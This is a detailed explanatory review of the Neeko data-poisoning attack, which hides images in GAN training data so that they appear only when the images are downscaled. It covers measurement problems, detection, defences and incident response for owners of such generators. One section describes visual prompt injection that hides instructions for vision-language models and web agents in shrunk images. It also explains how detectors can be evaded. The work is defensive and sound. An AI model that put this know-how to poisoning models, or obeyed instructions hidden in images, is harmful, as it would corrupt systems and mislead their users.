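The hidden images are also small, and Chu and colleagues argue that larger ones would be harder to hide and harder for the GAN to learn. Larger cover images could hide them without lowering the scaling factor. At a factor of 8, a 1024×1024 generator could hide 128×128 images, which would make the attack considerably more useful. Their experiments stop at 256×256, so they did not test whether a GAN would learn that many altered pixels.

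### How far to trust hijacking FID

Chu and colleagues stress that their high hijacking FIDs don't reflect how good the hidden images look, and their example pictures show recognisable avatars. They say they used FID because they had no better alternative. But if a high FID is a poor guide to image quality, FID is also a doubtful guide to which version of the attack works best.

Hijacking FID compares the generator's hidden images with those recovered from the camouflaged training images, not with the attacker's original collection. This makes little difference in the main experiments, because the Disguiser's hidden images barely differ from the originals. It could matter more with Robust Neeko, because the decoder processes both the training images and the generated ones, so any distortion it adds affects both and largely cancels out. The improvement of 10.72 may partly reflect this shared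 distortion. Comparing the decoder's output with the original avatars would reveal any such distortion.

The sorting step can also make the attack look more successful than it is. Chu and colleagues adjusted the classifier's score threshold to 0.60 to improve accuracy, but the classifier may still label outputs with half-formed hidden pictures as clean, which excludes them from the hijacking FID. A stricter threshold would probably improve the score even if the generator stayed the same.

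Small samples have the opposite effect, making FID too high on average. *M3-Score* (2026) measured this on radiology images. With the same real data and generator, the mean FID fell from 169.5 to 67.3 as the sample grew from 25 to 500 images. The bias shrinks as samples grow, but *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) warns that it can distort comparisons between models even at practical sample sizes.

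Chu and colleagues don't state how many images they used to compute each FID. They had sorted 10,000 outputs to measure the share that were camouflaged. If they took the camouflaged images from that set, they had only about 2,800 from which to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features. For digits, the bias from using so few images can hardly be much larger than the FID itself, 6.01. For avatars, which vary far more, the bias could be larger and account for part of the FID of 42.61.

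Chu and colleagues acknowledge one weakness of FID, its sensitivity to resizing, and cite Parmar and colleagues. Inception takes images of 299×299 pixels, so the software has to resize images of any other size first. Parmar and colleagues shrank the same FFHQ photographs from 1024×1024 to 299×299 with different methods and compared the results with copies made by Pillow's bicubic scaling. The photographs were identical, so the FID should have been close to zero. It was 0.64 for Pillow's bilinear scaling, 4.36 for PyTorch's and 7.43 for nearest-neighbour. For comparison, images from a StyleGAN v2 generator scored 2.98 against the real photographs when both sets were resized with Pillow's bicubic scaling.

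This is mainly a problem when someone resizes the two sets differently. When Parmar and colleagues used nearest-neighbour scaling on both, the generator scored 2.68, not far from 2.98. The full-size images in the hijacking experiments are smaller than 299×299, so the software enlarges them and skips no pixels. Resizing is therefore unlikely to have distorted original or stealth FID much, if Chu and colleagues resized both sets the same way.

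How the owner prepared the training set can matter more. Parmar and colleagues shrank FFHQ to 256×256 by different methods and trained a StyleGAN v2 on each version. Average FIDs ranged from 4.82 with nearest-neighbour scaling to 6.21 with Pillow's bicubic scaling. That 1.39-point gap is about as large as the 1.36 points that hijacking added, so an owner who sees such an increase has more ordinary explanations to consider before suspecting poisoning.

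Hijacking FID requires greater enlargement, because the software has to stretch a 16×16 picture from 256 pixels to 89,401 before Inception can process it. Inception also learned its features from ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that these features can give misleading scores even for ordinary photographs of faces. Blurry enlargements of digits and avatars are even less like the images Inception learned from.

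The choice of reference images affects FID in other ways too. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) ran a test like Lee and Kim's, where extra steps improve Stable Diffusion 1.5's individual pictures, but varied the reference set. FID also improved when the reference was FFHQ or a high-quality version of CelebA, but got worse with three more varied collections, including ImageNet. They attribute much of the difference to how tightly the reference images cluster in the feature space. This is mildly reassuring about original FID on faces, but they didn't test digits, avatars or X-rays. The hijacking FIDs of 6.01 for digits and 42.61 for avatars therefore don't mean that StyleGAN v2 learned digits seven times as well.

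FID also doesn't measure whether the generator makes new hidden pictures or copies those in its training set. A generator that had memorised thousands of avatars would score very well. Copies might be enough for some purposes, but an attacker motivated by parasitic computing needs pictures they don't already have.

Better measurements would have been fairly easy. For digits, an ordinary digit classifier could have checked whether the shrunken outputs are readable and whether all ten digits appear. For avatars, people could have tried to tell the recovered pictures from real ones, and a search for the closest training image would have exposed copying. The most useful comparison for judging the attacker's gain would be with a small GAN trained directly on the attacker's images, which would show how much the disguise reduces quality. Chu and colleagues report none of these checks, nor any significance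 tests for changes in FID. Mohus and colleagues do report such tests in their study of associative poisoning. In some of the tests on one of their GANs, the two-sided p-values for FID ranged from 0.03 to 0.81, so chance could easily explain some of the apparent changes.

### Two versions and no replication

Neeko appeared as a six-page conference paper, according to dblp's *Junjie Chu 0002*, a bibliography of the first author's work. The detailed scores come from the 16-page full version on Chu's website. Six pages were probably too few to cover all of these experiments, so the conference's reviewers may not have assessed all of them. The conference abstract mentions the Disguiser and tests on several datasets, but not the solver or the robust variant.

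The full version contains errors that careful review might have caught, including two different sizes for the DCGAN faces, a 75% poisoning rate labelled as 70%, and a caption that swaps the roles of the original and hidden datasets. These errors don't undermine the central finding, which the example pictures and the results from several GAN designs also support, but they are a reason not to read much into differences of a point or two between settings.

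Nobody outside the team appears to have repeated the experiments, and the code doesn't seem to be public. Chu's home page announces the paper's acceptance in March 2025 but doesn't link to any code. The GitHub repository for the earlier attack on classifiers, AhmedSalem2's *Model Hijacking*, contains only a notice that the code "will be released soon". An independent team could rebuild the basic attack without much trouble, because the datasets and StyleGAN are public and nearest-neighbour camouflage needs no special software. The main expense would be training the GANs.

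## Checking and treating images before training

An owner can do most of the checking for Neeko before training starts, using ordinary image software. A sensible order is:

1. Record who supplied each image, and keep the files exactly as they arrived.
2. Draw a random sample from each supplier.
3. Shrink the sampled images by several factors and methods, and look at the results.
4. Run automatic detectors on the samples, then on all the images from any supplier whose sample looks odd.
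5. Resize or otherwise treat the images that pass, in a way the suppliers can't predict.
6. Train the GAN on the treated images.

The checks come before the treatment because a treated image may still contain traces of the hidden one even if shrinking no longer reveals it. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure against Neeko, so the only support for it is separate evidence for each step.

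### Sampling by supplier

Here, a supplier is anyone who could have changed the files, such as a hospital, a contractor, a website or a single uploader's account. Checksums help narrow down which supplier changed them. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if any pixel does. If a hospital computes checksums when it exports its scans and the owner recomputes them on arrival, a mismatch shows that someone altered the files on the way. Checksums can't reveal changes made before the export.

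The attack's high poisoning rate makes sampling effective. If 30% of the whole training set is camouflaged, at least one supplier's images must be at least 30% camouflaged, however the attacker divides the work between accounts. When a share s of a supplier's images is camouflaged, a random sample of n images contains at least one of them with probability

$$1-(1-s)^n.$$

If 30% of the training images are camouflaged, a random sample of 20 has a 99.9% chance of including at least one. The chance is still 95% if the share is only 14%.

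Sampling each supplier's images separately is most useful when the attacker supplies a small share of the training set. Suppose one supplier provides 2% of the set and half of its images are camouflaged. A random sample of 59 images from the whole set would have a 45% chance of including at least one camouflaged image, while a random sample of ten from that supplier would have a 99.9% chance.

A dataset scraped from thousands of websites has too many sources to sample each one separately. The owner can instead sample each of the largest sources and take one random sample from all the others combined.

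Searching the training set for near-duplicates can also help find altered images. Chu and colleagues note that an attacker's cover images may come from the target's own training set. If the clean original is also in the set or publicly available, subtracting one image from the other shows the altered pixels. This works without knowing how the attacker shrinks the images, but only if both copies have been through the same processing.

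### The detection tests in the Neeko paper

Chu and colleagues conclude that their attack is hard to detect, based on three kinds of test.

The paper first considers a defender who knows nothing about the attack and uses a program to sort the images into groups. It tests three standard clustering methods on 200 celebrity faces, reportedly 30% of them camouflaged. DBSCAN put all 200 in one group. Agglomerative clustering made two groups, with 30 camouflaged images out of 61 in one and 70 out of 139 in the other. K-means did about the same.

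Those counts add up to 100 camouflaged images, or 50% of the set, so either the counts or the stated 30% must be wrong. The error doesn't change the conclusion that the sorting was useless, because both groups are about half camouflaged. But the test is weak. Chu and colleagues suggest that the methods grouped the faces by more prominent features such as hair colour, as one would expect when so few pixels differ. Clustering the shrunken images would make more sense, since faces and cartoon avatars look very different at 32×32 pixels.

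The next defender knows about image-scaling attacks and compares an image's colour histograms, which count the pixels at each brightness level, before and after shrinking it. Chu and colleagues shrank one clean and one camouflaged image from 256×256 pixels to 100×100, 50×50 and 32×32. The clean image's histogram hardly changed, while the camouflaged image's histogram changed clearly only at 32×32, the size of the hidden image. They infer that a defender would need many attempts to find the right size.

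The choice of sizes made detection look harder than it is. If nearest-neighbour scaling starts from the first column, less than 3% of the pixels in the 50×50 and 100×100 versions come from the hidden image. In a 64×64 version, a quarter would, because every second row and column coincides with an altered one. A defender who tried 64×64 would probably have noticed something wrong.

In their last test, Chu and colleagues examined the frequency spectrum, which describes an image as a sum of waves instead of a grid of pixels. The spectra of camouflaged images had regular speckles. The researchers treat this as a manual check because someone has to look at the spectra. An attacker can make the speckles fainter only by making the hidden image worse.

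The speckles follow from the regular spacing of the altered pixels. Let d be the 32×32 grid of changes that the attacker makes, one in each block of 8×8 pixels. If F_d is the spectrum of that small grid and F_Δ the spectrum of the changes across the full 256×256 image, then

$$|F_\Delta(u,v)| = |F_d(u \bmod 32,\; v \bmod 32)|.$$

The small spectrum repeats 64 times across the large one. Ordinary photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, near the centre of the spectrum, so the copies further out show up as a regular pattern. The starting column doesn't affect the size of the peaks, so a defender who uses the spectrum has to guess the hidden image's size but not its alignment.

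### Counting the settings a defender must try

Chu and colleagues say that effective detection needs human effort and could be costly when the training set is large or the poisoning rate is low. This cost can be estimated.

If the image hidden in a 256×256 training image is 16, 32, 64 or 128 pixels a side, and the attacker used nearest-neighbour, bilinear or bicubic scaling from OpenCV, TensorFlow, Pillow or PyTorch, there are 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 small versions of each training image to check. A sample of 20 images gives 960 small versions, which would fit on three ordinary computer screens. A person could look through them in a few minutes and would easily spot a cartoon avatar among faces.

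The hidden image could be a different size. Trying every size from 16 to 128 pixels with the same methods and libraries gives 1,356 versions per image, or about 27,000 for the sample. That is too many for a person to inspect comfortably, but a program could check them. The slowest figure that *Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports for its detector is 174 milliseconds per image on a desktop computer. At that speed, the whole search would take about 80 minutes.

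If a sample of a supplier's images reveals the setting, the owner can check the rest with that setting alone. This would take under two hours for 36,000 images.

So the claim that detection takes a lot of resources looks overstated for the basic attack at the poisoning rates Chu and colleagues tested. It is more reasonable at low rates. If only 1% of a supplier's images were camouflaged, the owner would need to sample about 300 to have a 95% chance of including one. But their experiments do not show that the attack works at rates that low. The count also covers only standard scaling methods, so it does not apply to Robust Neeko, which uses a trained decoder.

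### Detectors from image-scaling research

Earlier work on image-scaling attacks offers detectors that the Neeko paper does not report testing. Kim and colleagues combine three of them in Decamouflage:

- Shrink the image, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original. A clean face comes back as a blurry face, but a camouflaged one comes back as the hidden picture.
- Replace each pixel with the darkest one in its neighbourhood and compare the result with the original. This tends to bring out altered pixels that are darker than their surroundings.
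- Count the bright spots in the frequency spectrum, and treat more than one as a sign of an attack.

The researchers set the thresholds on one collection of photographs and tested them on another. When they knew the attack method, the combined detector classified 99.9% of images correctly, missing 0.2% of attack images and flagging no clean ones. When they did not know it, the detector classified 99.8% correctly, missing 0.3% of attack images and flagging 0.1% of clean ones.

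In their 2023 study of detection, Quiring and colleagues retested these methods alongside new ones. They tested on ImageNet photographs, with 585 clean images and 585 attack images for each combination of scaling method and library. They used half of the images to set each detector's threshold at 1% false alarms, and the other half to test it. These are some of the results for attacks that replace the whole small image, as Neeko does.

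| Detector | Accuracy | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of spectrum peaks from their expected positions | 100% | 0% |
| Strength of the spectrum at the expected positions | 99.90% | 0% |
| Comparison with a median-filtered copy | 99.80% | 0.05% |
| Shrink and enlarge, compare histograms | 98.85% | 0.49% |
| Shrink and enlarge, compare by PSNR | 98.54% | 0.49% |
| Darkest-pixel filter, best version | 85.15% | 1.66% |
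| Shrink and enlarge, compare colour scattering | 55.88% | 0.83% |
| Count of bright spots, as in Decamouflage | 50.00% | 0% |

Half of the test images were attacks, so an accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. Counting bright spots failed because ordinary pictures can have them too. Quiring and colleagues give the example of a car's radiator grille, whose regular bars produce strong ones. Their own frequency detectors check only the places where an attack at a given size would put bright spots, which excludes most of the natural ones.

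The two studies also had different results for colour histograms. Kim and colleagues found them unsuitable for telling attack images from clean ones, while Quiring and colleagues measured almost 99% accuracy. The later study is better evidence because it covers more libraries and scaling methods. Chu and colleagues also tried colour scattering, which compares how far pixels of each brightness lie from the centre of the image. It did poorly in the 2023 tests, so its failure in the Neeko paper is weak evidence of how better detectors would perform.

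Quiring and colleagues tested attackers who knew about the detectors and altered the spectrum to evade them. Accuracy fell to about 62% for one frequency detector and 63% for the other. The attack images also got visibly worse, with average PSNR falling from about 23 dB to 18–19 dB, well below the 25 dB that Chu and colleagues require.

Quiring and colleagues expect detectors that compare pixels directly to be harder to evade. Enlarging an image uses every pixel of the small version, so anything that shrinking reveals stays visible in the enlarged copy. To get past the median filter, an attacker would also have to alter the surrounding pixels, which people would notice. This argument is convincing, but it rests on the detectors' design and earlier tests of the filter, because the 2023 study did not run new attacks on the pixel-based detectors. The study recommends using both kinds of detector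 together. A majority vote among four detectors was right every time against ordinary attacks.

Results may be worse on a GAN's training set, mainly because the owner has to guess the scaling method and target size when checking for Neeko. Quiring and colleagues assume the defender knows both, since the defender's own software shrinks the images. Each extra guess adds another chance of a false alarm. With a 1% false alarm rate per setting, checking 48 independent settings would wrongly flag about 38% of clean images at least once. The owner should therefore worry less about single images that fail at scattered settings than about many images from one supplier that fail at the same setting.

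JPEG files could also cause false alarms. The edges of JPEG's 8×8-pixel blocks can produce spectrum peaks exactly where a hidden image would at a scaling factor of 8, and Quiring and colleagues adapted their peak formula from a model of JPEG blocks. They deliberately used varied scaling factors, so their low false-alarm rates may not apply to a set of JPEG photographs at a factor of 8. An owner can handle this by setting the threshold on trusted photographs saved in the same way and confirming any alarm with a shrink-and-enlarge comparison.

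These problems affect the exact error rates more than the overall conclusion. In 30% of the images, the basic attack leaves the kind of regular pattern that the detectors look for, and an owner needs to recognise only a few of these images.

### A multi-resolution check for hidden text

Recent work on a related attack is a reason not to rely on any one defence. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, study images that hide instructions for vision-language models, AI systems that answer questions about images. At 512×512 pixels, a model describes an ordinary scene, such as dense foliage. When the image is shrunk to 64×64, the model can read an instruction in it.

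The ScaleGuard detector uses a model to read the text in one full-size view of an image and nine smaller ones, made at three sizes with three scaling methods. It rejects the image if text that is absent from the large view appears consistently in the small ones. ScaleGuard rejected 28 of 70 attack images and none of 70 matched clean images. After the attacker adapted to it, it rejected 11 of 40 attack images and none of 40 clean ones. With no false alarms in 70 clean images, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%, which would mean wrongly rejecting nearly 5,000 images in a set of 120,000.

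The same study found that simple treatments barely helped. The attack succeeded 68% of the time without treatment, and 67% to 69% of the time after area resampling, median filtering or JPEG compression followed by area resampling.

The two attacks hide images differently, so averaging or filtering the training images may work against one but not the other. Zhao and colleagues' image generator builds letters out of the broad light and dark areas of a textured scene. Averaging keeps these broad shapes and removes the fine detail that distracts from them, so it can even make the letters easier to read. The basic version of Neeko stores its picture in isolated pixels, which averaging dilutes.

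ScaleGuard would be a poor detector for Neeko without changes. It is designed to detect text, and all three of its scaling methods blend pixels, whereas Neeko's main experiments use nearest-neighbour scaling. Its general idea of comparing an image with itself at several sizes is still useful. An auditor might as well inspect a few averaged versions too, because they would catch cruder attempts to hide a picture in broad shapes.

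### Resizing with averaging

Quiring and colleagues recommended area averaging in 2020 as a defence against ordinary image-scaling attacks. They found faint traces of the attack in the averaged images, but not enough for an image classifier to recognise the attacker's picture.

This defence works because the victim shrinks the images, but with Neeko the attacker shrinks them. If the training images are already the right size, the owner's software doesn't resize them, so switching to a secure resizing method changes nothing. Averaging helps only if the owner uses it to change the training images.

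An owner could ask for images at 512×512 pixels, for example, and average each 2×2 block to get 256×256. Suppose an attacker who doesn't expect this has altered one pixel in every 8×8 block. Averaging mixes each altered pixel with three clean ones, so a change of 64 brightness levels becomes a change of 16. If someone then shrinks the image by keeping only the affected pixels, the result is three parts face and one part avatar.

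Averaging small blocks of pixels weakens the hidden image a lot but does not remove it. GANs can learn very faint patterns, as the fingerprinting experiments showed, so the generator might still learn a faint version of the avatars. Averaging larger blocks weakens the hidden image further. With 4×4 blocks, the change of 64 levels would shrink to 4.

Resizing has a more serious limitation if the attacker knows about it in advance. Averaging by a fixed amount is predictable, so the attacker can allow for it when preparing the images. Owners should therefore avoid publishing the exact procedure and should choose part of it at random after the files arrive. For example, they could resize each image by a slightly different amount, though the faces would then vary slightly in size.

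JPEG compression is another option that takes little compute. In 2023 tests by Quiring and colleagues, an image classifier recognised the hidden picture in all of the uncompressed attack images, in 67% after compression at quality 80, and in 24% at quality 50. Compression therefore damages hidden pictures but doesn't reliably destroy them. Strong compression also leaves artefacts in the training images that the GAN may learn.

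### Random shifts and StyleGAN's augmentation

Since the hidden image depends on exact pixel positions, the owner could crop each training image at a random position, shifting its contents by 0 to 7 pixels horizontally and vertically. At a poisoning rate of 30%, only about 0.5% of the training set would then have altered pixels where the attacker expects them.

But the other images still contain the altered pixels, at different positions. A generator that learned the shifted data perfectly would still produce hidden images in 30% of its outputs, and an attacker could find them by trying all 64 alignments. It is unclear whether a real GAN would learn 64 versions of the pattern. StyleGAN v3 might learn them more easily than other designs, because it is built to move a whole picture together with its fine detail.

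Shifting the images by a fraction of a pixel should work better. A half-pixel shift in each direction with bilinear scaling spreads every altered pixel over four new ones, each with a quarter of the original change. This moves and weakens the hidden image, but it also makes the training images slightly less sharp.

Some versions of StyleGAN already shift images during training, but this probably doesn't provide the same protection. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method, adaptive discriminator augmentation. It applies random changes to every image the discriminator sees, real or generated, to stop it from memorising a small training set. The changes include mirroring, shifts by whole pixels, rotations and altered colours. Karras and colleagues designed the method so that these changes would not appear in the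 generator's output, and the 2025 survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* also describes it as "non-leaking".

The design works by skipping each change some of the time. Suppose the altered pixels start in column 0, and the training software shifts half of the images to the right by a random distance of 0 to 7 pixels. The discriminator then sees the altered pixels start in column 0 in 56.25% of the camouflaged images, and in each of the other seven columns in 6.25%. The generator's images go through the same random shifts, so it can match these proportions only by putting the altered pixels in column 0 before the shift, as the attacker wants.

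If the owner instead shifts the training files themselves, every starting column becomes equally common. The data no longer shows which column was original, so the generator learns to produce shifted images. Karras and colleagues saw this in an older method that let whole-pixel shifts leak into the output. Its generated faces were jittered, and the average of 10,000 of them was noticeably blurred. An owner who shifts the training files should expect the same jitter, by up to 7 pixels in the example above.

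Augmentation could still interfere with the attack in practice. Rotations and changes of scale blend neighbouring pixels, which makes the altered pixels fainter in some of the images the discriminator sees. Karras and colleagues also found, with a training set of only 2,000 images, that leaks become likely when the software applies a change more than about 80% of the time. Their method starts with no augmentation and adds more only if the discriminator begins to memorise, so a set of 120,000 images would probably get little. An owner can't rely on augmentation to stop the attack, and Chu and colleagues don't report whether they used it in their experiments.

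### Repairing selected pixels

Quiring and colleagues' other defence from 2020 uses a filter to repair the pixels that an attacker could have used. For each pixel that a given scaling method would read, the filter substitutes the median of the surrounding pixels that the method would not read. These come from a window that measures 16×16 pixels at a scaling factor of 8. The filter leaves all other pixels in the image unchanged.

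In tests on image classifiers that used the median filter, the classifier gave at least 99.6% of attack images the cover image's original label, and clean images kept their labels at least 98.9% of the time. A faster version, which copies a random pixel from the window instead of the median, recovered the original label for 88% to 98% of attack images. Attackers who knew about the median filter had to change about 40% of the pixels in each window before it began to fail, and changing even 20% left obvious marks.

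The owner has to tell the filter which pixels to repair. In the original setting, they know this from their own software. With Neeko, they would first have to find the attacker's scaling factor and alignment. At a factor of 8, repairing all 64 possible positions would mean replacing every pixel, which is ordinary median filtering and would blur the whole picture.

This makes the filter more useful after detection than before it. If an audit finds hidden pictures in valuable medical scans, for example, the owner could repair the scans instead of discarding them. The repaired pixels would still form a regular grid, and a median taken over 16×16 pixels may not match the pixels around it beside an eye or the edge of a rib. A GAN might learn to reproduce these small errors, which would no longer contain the attacker's picture but could lower the quality of the output.

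Chu and colleagues also propose cleaning the training set by denoising it with random, low-pass and non-local means filters. However, their reported example applies the non-local means filter to images from a hijacked generator. The filter weakened the hidden pictures but removed so much detail that FID rose to 43.03. This result does not show what would happen if an owner filtered the training images and then trained a new GAN.

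Nobody appears to have tested any of the treatments discussed here by applying it to a camouflaged training set, training a GAN on the result and checking whether the GAN still learned the hidden task. Averaging, JPEG compression, random shifts and pixel repair are supported only by good reasoning or classifier experiments. A fair test would also train a GAN on clean images given the same treatment, to measure how much the treatment reduces quality.

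### What changes with Robust Neeko

Robust Neeko weakens several of these defences. Without the attacker's decoder, an auditor who shrinks the samples with standard methods may see only small faces. The decoder also works on images that have been shifted or mirrored. Chu and colleagues don't report how well it works after averaging, JPEG compression or shifts by a fraction of a pixel.

The frequency detectors might still work on the robust version. The decoder has to turn a 256×256 image into a 32×32 one, and if it treats each 8×8 block of pixels the same way, the camouflage is likely to repeat every eight pixels too. This is only a guess, because Chu and colleagues report no detection tests on that version.

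The most dependable check is then to compare supplied images with their originals. An owner can ask each supplier for the unprocessed camera or scanner files behind a random sample of perhaps 20 images, repeat the agreed cropping and resizing, and subtract the results from the delivered files. Small differences from compression or rounding are normal, but differences that form a regular grid or look like a faint second picture are a warning sign. The supplier could refuse to provide the originals or fake them, but the owner can make the comparison without knowing the decoder or the size of the hidden image.

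## Testing a trained generator and acting on a finding

Someone who downloads or takes over a trained generator may have none of its training images, and must then look for hidden images in its output. The usual checks, measuring FID and looking at some samples, can't rule out hijacking. Camouflaged outputs look normal at full size, and a hijacked StyleGAN v2 had a very good FID of 3.98. Hidden content doesn't necessarily raise FID. When Yu and colleagues trained StyleGAN v2 on celebrity faces that all contained a hidden code, its FID was 6.23, compared with 6.41 for the same design trained on unmarked faces.

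### Sampling and shrinking

A better test is to generate images from ordinary random latent vectors, then shrink and inspect them. As with sampling training images, if a share s of the output is camouflaged, a sample of n images will contain no camouflaged ones with probability (1 − s)ⁿ.

In the Neeko experiments with faces, a classifier labelled about 28% of the outputs as camouflaged. At that rate, a random sample of 20 images has about a 0.14% chance (0.72²⁰) of containing no camouflaged images. For the chest X-rays, 22.37% of the outputs were labelled as camouflaged, so the chance is about 0.6%. If the rate were only 1%, a tester would need 299 images for a 95% chance of including at least one.

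The tester also has to recognise a hidden picture when it appears. If hidden pictures make up 28% of the output and the tester notices only half of those in the sample, the chance of missing them all in 20 images rises to about 5%. Checking another 20 images lowers it to about 0.2%.

These figures assume the tester shrinks the images with the right method, by the right factor and from the right starting pixel. If any of the three is wrong, even thousands of images may show only small faces.

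For nearest-neighbour scaling at a factor of 8, the tester can look at all 64 possible alignments at once. The small version for offset (a, b) takes every eighth row starting from row a and every eighth column starting from column b. Together the 64 versions use every pixel once, so they fit side by side in a picture the size of the original. An ordinary output gives a grid of nearly identical small faces, while a camouflaged output has one tile that shows something else. The tester doesn't need to know in advance what that will be.

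Doing this for factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16 on 20 images of 256×256 pixels gives 80 grids, which fit on about three computer screens. Images prepared for bilinear scaling should usually show up too, because the attacker changes all the blended pixels in a similar way. Factors that aren't whole numbers still require ordinary resizing to a range of sizes.

The tester should save the generator's raw pixels without lossy compression, which can spoil the test. The tester should also turn off truncation, a common setting that keeps latent vectors close to their average. *PTW* (2023), a study of watermarks for image generators, explains that truncation makes the outputs better but less varied. Truncation could also hide a hijacking. If 30% of latent vectors lie beyond a flat boundary and produce camouflaged images, halving every vector's distance from the average would cut that share to about 15%,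 and stronger truncation would cut it further.

### Hidden images that need a decoder

The sampling test may miss Robust Neeko because only someone with the attacker's decoder can retrieve its hidden images. An auditor without the decoder can look for signs of camouflage but probably can't see the images.

One way to test a suspect generator is to train a classifier to tell its outputs from those of a clean generator. *PTW* tested this on watermarked StyleGAN models, using labelled outputs from the same generator before and after watermarking. With at least 400 labelled images, the classifier was right more than 90% of the time. With 100 or fewer, it could not reliably detect watermarks of up to 40 bits.

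An auditor would rarely have a clean version of the same generator for comparison. A separately trained clean generator would also differ for reasons unrelated to poisoning, and *PTW* criticises earlier detection tests for not separating the two effects. High accuracy would therefore mean little unless the classifier did clearly worse at distinguishing two clean generators. Labelled examples also matter a great deal. Without any, Yu and colleagues got about 50% right when they tried to detect their fingerprints in a set of 250 marked and 250 unmarked images, which is no better than guessing.

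Frequency spectra may be more useful, since the robust camouflage probably repeats from block to block too. GANs can also produce regular patterns without being attacked, so a peak in the spectrum isn't proof of an attack. But a pattern caused by the generator's design should appear in nearly all outputs, and camouflage in only some. An auditor could measure the peak strength in a few hundred images and check whether the measurements fall into two groups. This is untested on Robust Neeko, so finding no such split would be only weak evidence that the generator wasn't hijacked.

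### Inspections designed for backdoors

Rawat and colleagues developed checks for generators that produce a forbidden picture when they receive a secret latent vector. Their main tests used small GANs trained on handwritten digits or everyday objects, with a cartoon devil's face as the forbidden picture.

| Inspection | Result on backdoored generators | Likely use against Neeko |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the architecture and weights | Exposed added branches and unusual blocks of zeros in small models, but the altered StyleGAN's weights looked normal | Very little, because the hijacked network has a standard design |
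| Generate a million images and find the closest to the target | Found nothing resembling the devil | Far fewer images are enough, but the tester must shrink them |
| Search for a latent vector that produces a suspected picture | Found the devil in three of four attacks on the digit GAN | Possible if the search compares shrunken outputs, but random sampling is easier |
| Remove the least active neurons | Disrupted the devil in three of four attacks, with little change to ordinary digits | Doubtful, because ordinary sampling uses the neurons behind the hidden task |

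The search came very close to the target for three of the four attacks on the digit GAN, with a squared distance of at most 0.1 between the target and the closest image it found. For the fourth attack, which adds new neurons to an existing network, the distance was 816, almost the same as the 821 for a clean generator. Rawat and colleagues suspect that this attack deprives the search of useful gradients. The search also requires some idea of what the target looks like.

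These checks are designed for outputs that almost never occur by chance but are obvious when they do. In a hijacked GAN, camouflaged outputs are common but look normal, so the number of images matters much less than how the tester examines them.

The same difference affects a repair Rawat and colleagues tried, in which they trained a new generator to copy the suspect one's ordinary outputs. The copy never learned to respond to the secret vector, so the devil disappeared in all four attacks. But a copy of a hijacked GAN would also learn to produce the camouflaged outputs. Discarding those outputs before training the copy might prevent this, though the sorting would have to be very accurate.

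### Treating the outputs

An owner who can't withdraw a generator immediately might alter its images before releasing them. Chu and colleagues tried a non-local means filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of pixels that have similar surroundings. It weakened the hidden pictures but severely reduced image quality, giving an FID of 43.03, compared with a stealth FID below 5 for their face generators. They don't specify which of their FID versions gave 43.03, or measure how recognisable the hidden pictures remained. They report similar results for a random filter and a low-pass filter, but give no figures.

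Lighter treatments do less damage, but the evidence for them is patchy:

| Treatment | Basic Neeko | Robust Neeko |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by one pixel | Measured on examples: ordinary shrinking no longer reveals the hidden image. Inferred: trying other alignments recovers it | Measured: hidden images survived small shifts |
| Average each 2×2 block into one pixel | Inferred: each altered pixel keeps a quarter of its change | Not measured |
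| JPEG compression | Inferred from tests on camouflaged photographs: weakens hidden images but doesn't reliably remove them | Not measured |

Of these, averaging is probably the best choice against the basic attack, but it halves the width and height of the images.

Watermark research suggests that patterns read by a trained decoder are harder to remove. In *PTW*'s tests on StyleGAN v2, the watermark carried about 43 bits of usable information. About 42 remained after JPEG compression and 40 after cropping or added noise. Shrinking the images and enlarging them again with a neural network left 33, but raised FID from 5.4 to 11.5. Yu and colleagues could read at least 75% of their fingerprint's bits at JPEG quality 50. A hidden picture may be more fragile than a code, but an owner shouldn't assume that light compression stops Robust Neeko.

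If the tester has found the right scaling setting, discarding camouflaged outputs makes more sense than altering every output. The service would shrink each new image, classify the small version, and release the full-size image only if the small one looks clean. If 28% of outputs were camouflaged, discarding them all would require generating about 39% more images to release the same number. A classifier that missed 7% of the camouflaged images and rejected no clean ones would leave hidden pictures in about 2.7% of the released images.

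The owner could also use the attacker's steering method in reverse, to move latent vectors towards clean images. The accuracy of this is unknown, so the service would still need to check the results.

### Responding to a finding

Before acting on a suspicious picture, the tester should confirm it by generating a new batch at the same setting and looking for similar pictures. One odd image might be an ordinary defect, but different cartoon avatars in a quarter of the images are very unlikely to be an accident.

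The owner then needs to preserve the evidence before anyone cleans or deletes anything. This includes:

- the generator's weights and, if available, the discriminator's
- the latent vectors or random seeds that gave the camouflaged images, with the outputs saved losslessly
- the scaling method, factor and offset that revealed them
- the training files exactly as they arrived, with delivery records and checksums

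Some images are illegal to keep or copy, so an owner who finds anything of that kind should get legal advice before duplicating it.

The owner can trace the supplier by shrinking the original training files at the setting that revealed hidden pictures in the generator's outputs, then counting the hidden pictures from each source. If they are concentrated in one supplier's files, the poison entered through those files, but the supplier may not be responsible because an intruder could have altered them. Someone who has only the generator has to ask whoever trained it for the training data. If that party refuses or no longer has the files, there is little reason to keep using the model.

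Withdrawing the generator is the safest choice, at least until the owner knows what the hidden pictures show. Filtering its output might be acceptable for a while if the pictures are handwritten digits, but much less so if they are illegal or abusive. If the weights are public, filtering is almost useless because anyone can run the generator without the filter.

Rawat and colleagues expect a company in this position to examine everything it made with the generator and, in the worst case, notify its customers. Examining the output is easier after a basic Neeko attack than after a backdoor, because the company can shrink its stored images at the known setting and count how many are camouflaged. Models trained on those images also need testing, since they may have learned the same pattern.

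### Fine-tuning or retraining

The most dependable repair is to remove the camouflaged images and train a new generator from scratch. If all of them are removed, the new generator has nothing from which to learn the hidden task. For FFHQ with a 30% poisoning rate, 49,000 of the 70,000 images would remain. *PTW* estimates that training StyleGAN v3 on FFHQ takes 482 GPU-hours at 256×256 pixels and 1,161 at 1024×1024 on A100 data-centre GPUs. On a machine with eight A100s, that is about two and a half days and six days, respectively.

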